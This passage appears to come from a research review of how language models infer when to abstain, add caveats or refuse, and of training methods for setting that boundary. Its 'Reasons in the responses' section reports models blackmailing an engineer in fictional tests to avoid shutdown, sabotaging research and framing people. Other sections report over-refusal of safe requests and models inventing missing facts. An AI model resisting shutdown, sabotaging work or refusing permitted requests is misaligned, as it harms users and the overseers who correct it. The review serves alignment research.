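| Chance of being right | Average reward, errors free | Errors cost 1 | τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Abstaining scores zero in every column, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third.

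The training method compares several of the model's responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose that, under Wei and colleagues' rewards, two of eight responses are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average is −0.25, so training makes abstention more likely. With four right and two wrong instead, the average is 0.25 and abstention becomes less likely. But if all eight responses are answers, training has no abstention to reinforce, and Terven and colleagues point out that changing τ then has no effect on what the model learns.

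Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions without letting it search for information. On average, their method reduced wrong answers from 53.1% of responses to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With R-Tuning, 33.5% of responses were wrong and 19.9% were correct. When training penalized abstentions as much as errors, the model almost stopped abstaining, and 63.3% of its responses were wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method teaches "genuine recognition of the knowledge boundary".

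### Whether the model learned when to abstain

Training can lower the error rate without improving the trigger, because a model may also get better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. They compare a trained model with its untrained starting point plus a filter, which lets the model answer everything and then withholds the answers that seem least certain. Both answer the same share of questions, c. The error rate among the answers is

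r = r₀/c − G_answer − ((1 − c)/c) × G_abstain

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. G_answer is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. G_abstain is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

For example, suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 25 of those 40, and corrects three of the other 15 errors. That leaves 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. The formula gives the same result, 57% − 4% − 36% = 17%.

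Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to Wei and colleagues' method with three models and three sets of questions. On average, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions were on questions the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the average probability of the answer's words, but 84.6% for one that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied. The trained models' remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

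This is good evidence that the starting model already had a usable signal of its own ignorance, as the pretraining view suggests. Abstention training taught the models to act on such a signal, but it didn't make them better than a good filter at choosing when to abstain.

The models also responded very little to the payoffs. If abstaining earns s instead of zero, a model with probability p of being correct should answer when 2p − 1 is greater than s. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried s values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, for which a model should answer when p is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. The share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of trivia questions.

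That could still be correct behavior if the models had between a 25% and 75% chance of success on only a few questions. Terven and colleagues' results make this explanation less convincing. They told Qwen3-14B in the prompt which threshold to use, and raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. A separate program that estimated whether the original model's answers were correct released about 41% of them at the lower threshold and 21% at the higher one. By that estimate, about 20% of the answers fell between the two thresholds, and the trained model should have declined those questions at the higher one.

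One possible cause is that abstention removes the information needed to correct it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how a model can collapse into abstaining. As the model abstains more, the penalty that should hold it near its starting point fades. The reward signal fades too, because training can't reward correct answers that the model never gives.

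### The trade-off between abstaining and answering

A model that abstains more often will abstain on more of the questions it can't answer, even if it abstains at random, so tests need answerable questions too. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after March 2025 and 700 about older ones. The models could search only the older pages of a wiki. One question is how much protection copper horse armor gives, but those pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The right response is to say that the information is missing. Qwen3 32B instead answered that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and so gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error because the model couldn't know that.

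Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, and a version fine-tuned for abstention did so on 89.3%. But the fine-tuned version attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Two other models trained to abstain showed the same pattern. All three were at or near the best trade-offs between abstaining and answering that ordinary models achieved, so training had mostly changed how often they abstained.

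Each question also followed a short scene from the game, such as riding a horse across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, all ten models they tested abstained correctly more often. A familiar scene may make an unfamiliar question seem answerable, but the scenes also led the search toward familiar pages that didn't help.

To avoid the trade-off, Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose training a model only to answer correctly and leaving abstention to a filter. At the same share of questions answered, the error rate was on average 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with Wei and colleagues' method. The 1.5-point advantage came entirely from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the error rate was slightly higher than with Wei and colleagues' method. But the filter's threshold can be changed at any time, unlike abstention that is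 trained into the model.

A filter can still fail on new kinds of questions. Terven and colleagues trained an answer-checking program on TriviaQA. On new questions from that set, it released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter released 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On Google search questions, their program still ranked answers better than the simpler filter, but its average score was lower than the model would have earned by never answering. The program could still help detect when the model didn't know the answer, but the threshold it had learned on TriviaQA didn't suit these questions.

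### Reasoning training and the "Unknown" option

Training only for correct answers can make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Many left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and did worse even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information.

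These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in October 2026. When models had no wiki pages to search, turning on their reasoning mode significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. The models more often denied that the new item existed. With retrieved pages, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

A likely reason, based on the payoff calculation, is that a model never gains by abstaining if only correct answers earn a reward. The model may still have the signal after it stops abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often wrote doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer, and that a system prompt describing when to abstain restored some of the abstentions. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy often weakened simple measures of confidence in Llama,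 but a probe refitted after training worked about as well as before.

A model can also abstain because of how a question is laid out. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent commercial models true-or-false logic problems. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

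Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate abstention when they could have answered. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option from problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. But guessing alone would get half right. If the models solved a share s of the problems and guessed the rest, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.66, so s is about a third. On this estimate, the models couldn't reliably solve most of the problems they had abstained on. They also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer. So the extra option seems to make the models abstain more readily, while real uncertainty still affects which problems they abstain on.

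Choosing "Cerulean" may also be more than a superficial habit. A third choice after "true" and "false" can hardly mean anything except "neither", and one model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The models' explanations were less reasonable. When asked why they had abstained, they called the problem unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every problem had an answer. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards the same words whether a question has no answer or is too hard for the model, so the model never learns to distinguish the two. The effect was stronger in small instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but this difference largely disappeared in larger models.

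### Whether caveats follow risk

A caveat has a trigger that is partly in the request and partly in the model. If a model's answer is wrong with probability 1 − p and a wrong answer would do harm H, the expected harm is

(1 − p) × H

We can tell a good deal about H, the harm a mistake would do, from the request, since a mistake about a drug overdose is worse than one about a mild rash. But p, the chance of a mistake, depends on the model. Well-placed caveats should become more common as either H or p rises.

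In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models add medical disclaimers. They put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional, but not advice to see a doctor. Disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

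Disclaimers followed the topic of the question more clearly than its danger. Across all the models and years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drugs. Sharma and colleagues didn't rate the risk of each question, and some questions about mental health are very serious. But if danger triggered the disclaimers, the rate for emergencies would probably not be so much lower than the rates for symptoms and mental health.

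With medical images, the models' caveats did follow the severity of the case to some extent. Models were significantly more likely to add a disclaimer to images showing pneumonia, malignant skin conditions or suspicious mammograms than to normal or benign ones. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of mammograms overall and to 52% of those in the most suspicious category.

There is much less evidence on whether caveats follow the model's own chance of error. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes AI disclaimers as often repeated regardless of topic, confidence or risk, but does not measure this. Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses added fewer disclaimers to their answers about images, with a correlation of −0.64. This is consistent with caveats reflecting ignorance, but developers may instead have removed disclaimers from newer models, which are also more accurate.

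Sharma and colleagues suggest checking whether models omit disclaimers more often when they are confident, including when they are wrong. This comparison within one model would be more informative than their present figures, which would be the same whether a model added disclaimers to a random tenth of its answers or to the tenth most likely to be wrong.

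## Whether contrast cases, reasons or stated rules fix the boundary

The four views imply different remedies for training data that don't show what triggers a behavior. If models learn surface cues, developers should add contrast cases in which the cue appears without the behavior. If models infer a character, it should help to train on responses that give reasons, because reasons reveal more about a speaker than the act alone does. If models infer rules, developers might only need to state the rule somewhere in training. On the pretraining view, models have mostly learned the boundary already, so ordinary examples that keep the behavior infrequent overall should work about as well as more elaborate methods.

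### Pairs on either side of the boundary

No number of refused weapons requests can rule out refusing everything, but a single answered question about fireworks can.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach a boundary that runs through the middle of a topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion, but to keep answering factual questions about the same elections. Their training minimizes

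Σ −log p(refusal | request) + Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

with each part weighted by its number of tokens. The sum on the left runs over harmful requests and is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, also called cross-entropy. The sum on the right runs over benign requests and penalizes the model p for moving away from p₀, a frozen copy from before training:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(w) log(p₀(w) / p(w))

where w runs over the possible next tokens. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. To simplify, suppose there are only two possible outputs, a refusal and an answer, and the original model refuses a harmless question 2% of the time. The penalty is then 0.05 if the trained model refuses 10% of the time and 0.6 if it refuses half the time. The penalty preserves the original model's mistakes too, so it suits only requests that the model already handled well.

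When training included no benign examples, the refusals spread far beyond politics. In one version, refusals of harmful political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2% before training. Bianchi and colleagues had reported a milder form of this problem in 2023. A few hundred safety examples made their models much safer, but too many made them refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

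López-Ávila and colleagues made contrast cases by having a model rewrite harmful requests as benign ones on the same subject. They added about 5,000 of these to training data with about 32,000 refusals, then tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and benign requests. The last column shows the odds of refusing a harmful request divided by the odds of refusing its benign counterpart.

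| Training | Harmful refused | Benign refused | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without benign counterparts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 23 |
| With benign counterparts | 87.7% | 4.2% | 165 |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones. If the added examples had only lowered the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request, the refusal rate on harmful requests would have fallen to 50%. So the model became much better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, which the simplest form of the pretraining view doesn't predict.

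This result comes from only one topic and one training run. The same procedure also generated the training and test pairs, so the model may partly have learned how that procedure words a benign request. Showing that the pairing itself matters would also require training a model on the same number of political questions that weren't counterparts of harmful ones.

The source of the benign responses also mattered. Using general requests instead of political ones, López-Ávila and colleagues compared responses borrowed from another dataset with responses written by Qwen3-8B itself and checked by a classifier. Using the model's own responses lowered false refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe responses. This may be because the penalty applies at each token of a given response, so with a borrowed response it preserves the model's behavior partway through text the model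 would seldom write. The classifier's checks may also have helped.

A dataset can also lack hard cases on the harmful side. López-Ávila and colleagues generated refusals by instructing the model to refuse, but a single attempt failed on 20% of the harmful requests. Dropping those requests would leave a boundary based on the easier ones. They reduced the failures to 0.2% by retrying with stronger instructions, though they don't claim that this produced the best final model.

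### Reasons in the responses

Developers can write contrasting pairs only if they know roughly where the boundary lies, and they can't anticipate every situation an autonomous agent will meet. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which then consisted mostly of chat without tools. They think that in other settings the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories, rather than on its safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

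They trained Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it then committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Such scenarios, with responses that discuss ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
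| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI in the training data behaved well in every row, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues got the better responses by adding instructions about ethics and openness to the system prompt, then deleted those instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the AI wouldn't take the harmful option. In Kim and Kim's work, refusals that gave only a rationale also led to fewer false refusals than stock statements did, though perhaps for a different reason.

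The advice data are more striking because they hardly resemble the test. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself must act. It is hard to find a surface cue that the two settings share, but a character who gives thoughtful advice about honesty would probably also behave honestly.

However, giving reasons wasn't enough. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, even though the unrevised responses came from a model told to follow the constitution and presumably gave reasons too. The rewriting may have improved both the advice and the reasons, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

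These tests also count only harmful acts, so they don't show whether the model became reluctant to do similar things that are legitimate, such as reporting a colleague's real misconduct.

A good score can be misleading even on tests of harmful behavior. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

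Written reasons may not be the only way to get broad improvement. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the training domains. Kutasov and colleagues also found that more varied training helped. When they added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to ordinary chat tasks, behavior in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tasks never required the tools.

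### Reasons in midtraining documents

Developers can also supply reasons before fine-tuning, in a stage called midtraining, by training a base model on documents that explain how an assistant should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

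Model spec midtraining, a method from Li and colleagues, trains a model on documents that explain the values behind a behavior before fine-tuning teaches the behavior itself. In one test, the documents tied a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and fine-tuning then taught only the liking. If the model had learned the reason, fine-tuning should have made it favor affordable or American things more generally, depending on which reason the documents gave.

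Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this test on six models. They point out that documents about America may make a model more pro-American without any help from the cream cheese examples. To isolate the combined effect on a trait T, they calculated

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

If pro-American answers made up 10% with neither documents nor fine-tuning, 20% with documents only, 15% with fine-tuning only and 40% with both (invented numbers), the result would be 15 points. A result of zero would mean the documents hadn't changed what the model learned from the examples. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

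The method did better on agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time before training, 48% after fine-tuning on good examples with reasoning, and 5% when midtraining came before the fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues got nearly the same figures from the published models. They then trained their own versions, replacing some of the good examples with bad ones. When 2% of the examples were bad, the model misbehaved 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. When 20% were bad, the midtrained model misbehaved 67% of the time, about as often as before training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

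### When the examples contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues studied the same weakness in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow the Charter, a list of fairness rules that don't depend on price. Another described AIs that maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. After midtraining, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice. The test used cases where the motives conflicted.

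With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed. The model with Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the one with profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. But when 2% of the examples favored the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% and 46%.

Bayes' rule helps explain this result. The 98% of examples that fit both motives equally well are no evidence for either. The other 164 are contrast cases, and all of them favor profit over the Charter. Suppose midtraining made the Charter 10,000 times as probable as profit, and each contrast case is ten times as likely if the model should seek profit. Four contrast cases would then bring the odds to even. Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, but the calculation shows how a few clear examples can outweigh millions of tokens of documents.

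After training with the 2%, the model followed the Charter less often as the Charter's choice became more expensive, as if it had learned to weigh fairness against cost rather than swap one motive for the other. In conversation it still knew and endorsed the Charter about as much as before, so asking it about its rules wouldn't have revealed the change.

Even without contradictions, documents were a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. Models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two missing clauses, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

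One experiment used an invented programming language, Python 4, with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. Fine-tuning demonstrated four rules and omitted four others that the midtraining documents had taught. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the omitted rules fell from 75% to 50%. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, use of the omitted rules fell from 48% to 9%. The fine-tuning solutions didn't use the omitted rules, but presumably didn't break them either, so omitting a rule was apparently enough to weaken it. This is a problem for developers who hope to demonstrate a few principles in fine-tuning and rely on midtraining for the rest.

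The kind of training that follows also matters. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, a Charter-trained Gemma 4 model was 34 points more likely to follow the Charter than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar loss in a model about the size of o4-mini. Documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs affected answers to questions that closely resembled the documents, but after training in reasoning, they made no significant difference on average in agent tests. Those documents were fictional scenarios rather than a specification, and the later training included no safety examples that could have reinforced them.

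### Rules that only the teacher sees

A developer can also state the rule to one model and train another to behave as if it had seen the rule. In this method, called context distillation, a teacher model receives the rule with each request, and a student model learns to match the teacher's responses from the request alone. Kutasov and colleagues used a less systematic version of this when they collected responses under an instruction and then deleted the instruction.

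A teacher that follows a stated rule shows the behavior only where the rule calls for it, so the rule can be used to label contrast cases automatically, provided the training requests include some where it applies and some where it doesn't. If the teacher is a copy of the original student, training the student to match it where the rule doesn't apply also preserves the student's normal behavior, much as López-Ávila and colleagues' penalty does.

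In the older, off-policy version, the student trains on responses that the teacher wrote. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the responses and minimize the average over tokens of

KL(student(· | request, text so far) ‖ teacher(· | rule, request, text so far))

With the two models in this order, the penalty is largest when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher assigns low probability, so the student learns to avoid its own mistakes.

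Ye and colleagues tested this with a long system prompt for deciding whether statements violate safety standards. Llama-3.1-8B was right 70.7% of the time without the prompt and 75.3% with it. After distillation, it was right without the prompt 77.2% of the time with the off-policy method and 79.6% with the on-policy one. The two methods worked about equally well on a smaller Llama model.

In a test for side effects, Qwen2.5-3B kept its original accuracy on medical questions after the safety prompt was distilled into it on-policy, and it scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy student. This is good evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting. It is weaker evidence about whether the student learned the trigger, because a model could answer medical questions correctly and still add safety warnings that the rule doesn't require.

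In on-policy training, a student can't learn much from responses it never writes. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected mathematics problems that a student had failed in all 128 attempts. A teacher with helpful context did much better on these problems. Off-policy distillation passed on much of that ability to the student, while on-policy distillation passed on very little. On problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, on-policy distillation worked better.

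In another test, the student took longer to learn longer answers on-policy, because it had to get the beginning right before it could practice the rest. This suggests that on-policy distillation would more easily teach a model when to use a behavior it already has, such as a refusal, than teach it an unfamiliar procedure. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the teacher rewrites only the part of a response where the student went wrong.

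### Rules that the model recalls

Context distillation teaches the student the behavior but not necessarily the rule. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the relevant parts before answering.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how to build the training data. A strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policies, then writes its reasoning and a response. The developer deletes the policies from these examples, filters the examples with a reward model, and fine-tunes another model on those that remain. The reasoning stays in the data, so the model can learn to recall and apply a policy that the prompt doesn't contain. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new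 AI safety approach may apply to AGI* describes a further stage of reinforcement learning in which the model practices applying the rules.

The method makes the trigger depend on two steps:

p(response | request) = Σ p(rule | request) × p(response | request, rule)

where the sum runs over the rules the model might recall. If it recalls the right rule 90% of the time and then follows it 95% of the time, it will act on that rule in about 86% of cases. Recalling the rule also puts it in the text the model is working from. That should help, because Lampinen and colleagues found that models often draw conclusions from facts in a prompt that they can't draw from the same facts after fine-tuning.

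Either step can fail. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, Baines and colleagues' reasoning model often used ideas from the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. This isn't a test of deliberative alignment, because they had not trained the model to apply the Charter in its reasoning, but it does show that a model can recall a rule without acting on it.

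OpenAI tested both whether models reject harmful requests and whether they allow appropriate ones. The Decoder reports that o1 did notably better on these tests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old. They also differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of o1's advantage came from the stated rules.

### Documents that state when a mode applies

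The most direct approach is to tell the model explicitly what the trigger is. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* did this with documents about an invented marker. The documents described AIs that may give harmful advice for research purposes when the marker is present, and that behave well otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in every system prompt.

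Without the marker, the model gave risky advice on similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no such documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The documents therefore helped confine the risky behavior to the marked context, while harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still spread beyond it, as they should.

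But the table shows that the model was misaligned outside the stated boundary, under prompts that lacked the marker and named some other mode.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the rates were 0% and 2% under all four prompts. So the model had inferred a trigger closer to "any special mode" than to the marker named in the documents.

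More documents didn't reliably help either. In a separate series of runs, risky advice fell to 26% with 300 million tokens of documents but rose back to 38% with 1.8 billion. The researchers suggest that models learn "AIs give harmful advice" more easily than the condition attached to it, though they didn't test this. The method also worked inconsistently in a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, reduced risky advice more and did about equally well on the broader tests.

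### Accuracy, cost and what each method misses

The evidence at the boundary itself is strongest for contrast cases, because López-Ávila and colleagues tested close pairs and counted both kinds of error. The main results for reasons and midtraining measure misbehavior but not excessive caution. Context distillation has preserved unrelated skills well, but that doesn't show that a model will apply a rule only where it belongs.

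Contrast cases also take fairly little labor and compute. A model can generate several thousand of them, and López-Ávila and colleagues ran each training job on a single GPU. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* needed only 3 million tokens, though each example went through several rounds of writing and revision. Deliberative training can also use little data. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, paired them with 41,000 requests and selected about 1,000 examples for training. But a model that reasons about policies must generate extra tokens every time it answers. Midtraining takes the most data, with 190 million tokens of documents in the main Charter experiment and 300 million for the invented marker.

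Contrast cases, reasons and stated rules fail in different ways. Contrast cases don't fix the boundary in situations where nobody wrote a pair, and a mislabeled pair quickly teaches the wrong boundary. Reasons apply to situations that no example covers, but a few contradictory examples can outweigh them. A stated rule works only if the model applies it correctly, and if a teacher model misreads the rule, the student model will learn its mistakes.

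None of the four views predicts all of this. The large effect of benign counterparts fits the surface-cue view, although a model that infers rules would also benefit from examples that rule out wrong rules. The advice data are some of the best evidence for the character view. But if models readily learned rules from descriptions, the Charter's missing clauses and the invented marker should have worked better.

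A developer could also combine these methods by giving a teacher the written rule and the reasons for it, having it answer close pairs of contrast cases on either side of the boundary, and training the student on the results. The answers would show the student where the rule stops applying. People would still need to check the hardest pairs, since a written rule is most likely to be unclear there and the teacher's mistakes would do the most damage.

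## How to test whether the inferred trigger is the intended one

To find out which trigger a model has inferred, a developer has to test it on inputs where the possible triggers would lead to different behavior. For example, a model that refuses requests for help building a bomb could be responding to the danger or to the word "bomb". Asking it how to make bath bombs can show which, because that request contains the word but is harmless.

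The developer first writes down the intended trigger, precisely enough that two people would usually agree whether it covers a given input. "Harmful requests" is too vague. "Requests for help in injuring someone" is better, since it at least clearly excludes questions about tax fraud.

The next step is to list other possible triggers that fit the training data equally well. These include any feature that all the refused requests share and all the answered ones lack, such as a topic, a word, a format or a system prompt. The pretraining and character views suggest triggers that are harder to spot, such as whatever the base model already tended to refuse, or whatever would worry a timid person.

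For each rival trigger, the developer then builds one group of inputs where only the intended trigger is present and another where only the rival is, and measures how often the behavior appears in each. Some inputs should resemble the training data, since a behavior may appear only on prompts that do. The developer should also test the model from before the training on the same inputs, because any difference between groups that it already shows didn't come from the new data.

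Testing every combination of k yes-or-no features takes 2^k groups, so two features need four groups and five need 32. A developer who can't fill all of them can use one group per rival trigger, but only the full set shows whether the behavior depends on two features together, as in a model that refuses only when a request is both about weapons and phrased as an order.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests but suspects that violent words trigger its refusals instead. The table shows invented refusal rates for each kind of request.

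| | Violent words | No violent words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless request | 40% | 3% |

If harm alone set the trigger, the two columns would be the same. If words alone did, the two rows would be. The average effect of each feature is the change in refusals when that feature is added and the other stays fixed:

harmful intent: ((95 − 40) + (80 − 3)) / 2 = 66 points

violent words: ((95 − 80) + (40 − 3)) / 2 = 26 points

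Intent affects refusals more than the words do, but the words still matter a good deal. They add 37 points to the refusal rate for harmless requests and 15 points for harmful ones. Part of that gap is a ceiling effect, since the rate for harmful requests is already 80% without the words and can't rise by 37 points. But the ceiling doesn't explain all of it, because the words also multiply the odds of refusal by about 22 for harmless requests and about 5 for harmful ones.

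The averages shouldn't replace the four rates. A second model might refuse 95% of harmful requests with violent words and 45% of those without, but only 5% and 3% of the corresponding harmless requests. Its average effects are also 66 points for harm and 26 for violent words. But it rarely refuses harmless requests, and it answers more than half of the harmful requests that have no violent words. The first model needs more training on harmless requests with violent words, and the second needs more on harmful requests without them.

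Testing only some of the cells can hide either problem. In everyday data, harmful requests often contain violent words and harmless ones seldom do, so a tester might compare only the 95% with the 3% and conclude that both models are nearly perfect. A benchmark like XSTest, whose safe and unsafe questions use similar wording, covers mainly the left-hand column. It would reveal the first model's problem (95% and 40%) but miss the second's (95% and 5%).

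With 100 independent prompts in each cell, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is about 10 points for the 40% rate and 7 points for each average effect. This is precise enough to tell 66 from 26, but not to choose between two versions of a model that differ by 5 points.

The cells also have to differ only in the features that define them. Harmful requests in mild language tend to be vaguer, and a model may answer a vague request because the harm is less clear. In that case, some of the 15-point drop from 95% to 80% would be due to intent after all. One remedy is to have people rate how harmful each request is without knowing its cell, and then to compare requests with similar ratings.

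### Where the design comes from

Linguists developed this kind of test to study which grammatical rules a learner prefers. In "the dogs play", the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun, so the sentence fits two rules. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees only with its subject, because the nearest noun, "donkey", is singular.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used this example in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* to test whether evidence from one stage of training carries over to the next. They trained small models on 50 million tokens of one language and then on 50 million tokens of English. They removed the sentences that could distinguish the two rules from the English data, but included such sentences in the first stage for some models and not others. They then measured how often each model gave a grammatical English sentence a higher probability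 than its ungrammatical counterpart, where guessing would score 50%.

| First language | No separating sentences | Separating sentences in first stage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The column without separating sentences is the control. Comparing the 61.5% with it shows that the evidence accounts for only about half of the 11-point gain over guessing. The smaller gains are also fragile, since the German evidence lowered the score by 2.5 points on a second test with far fewer sentences, taken from real text.

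An older study is closer to the trigger problem because it concerns fine-tuning. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained models to sort sentences into two classes that differed in two features. In one task, every sentence in the first class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while those in the second had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. They also came from different templates from the training sentences, so a model couldn't succeed by recognizing a training sentence's pattern. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

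Warstadt and colleagues first trained each model on every feature alone, with no competing feature. If a model can't learn a feature even then, its failure to use that feature in the main test isn't evidence about its preferences. Tests of triggers need the same control. If a small model answers harmful requests that are mildly worded, the developer should check whether it can recognize them as harmful before concluding that it prefers to rely on wording.

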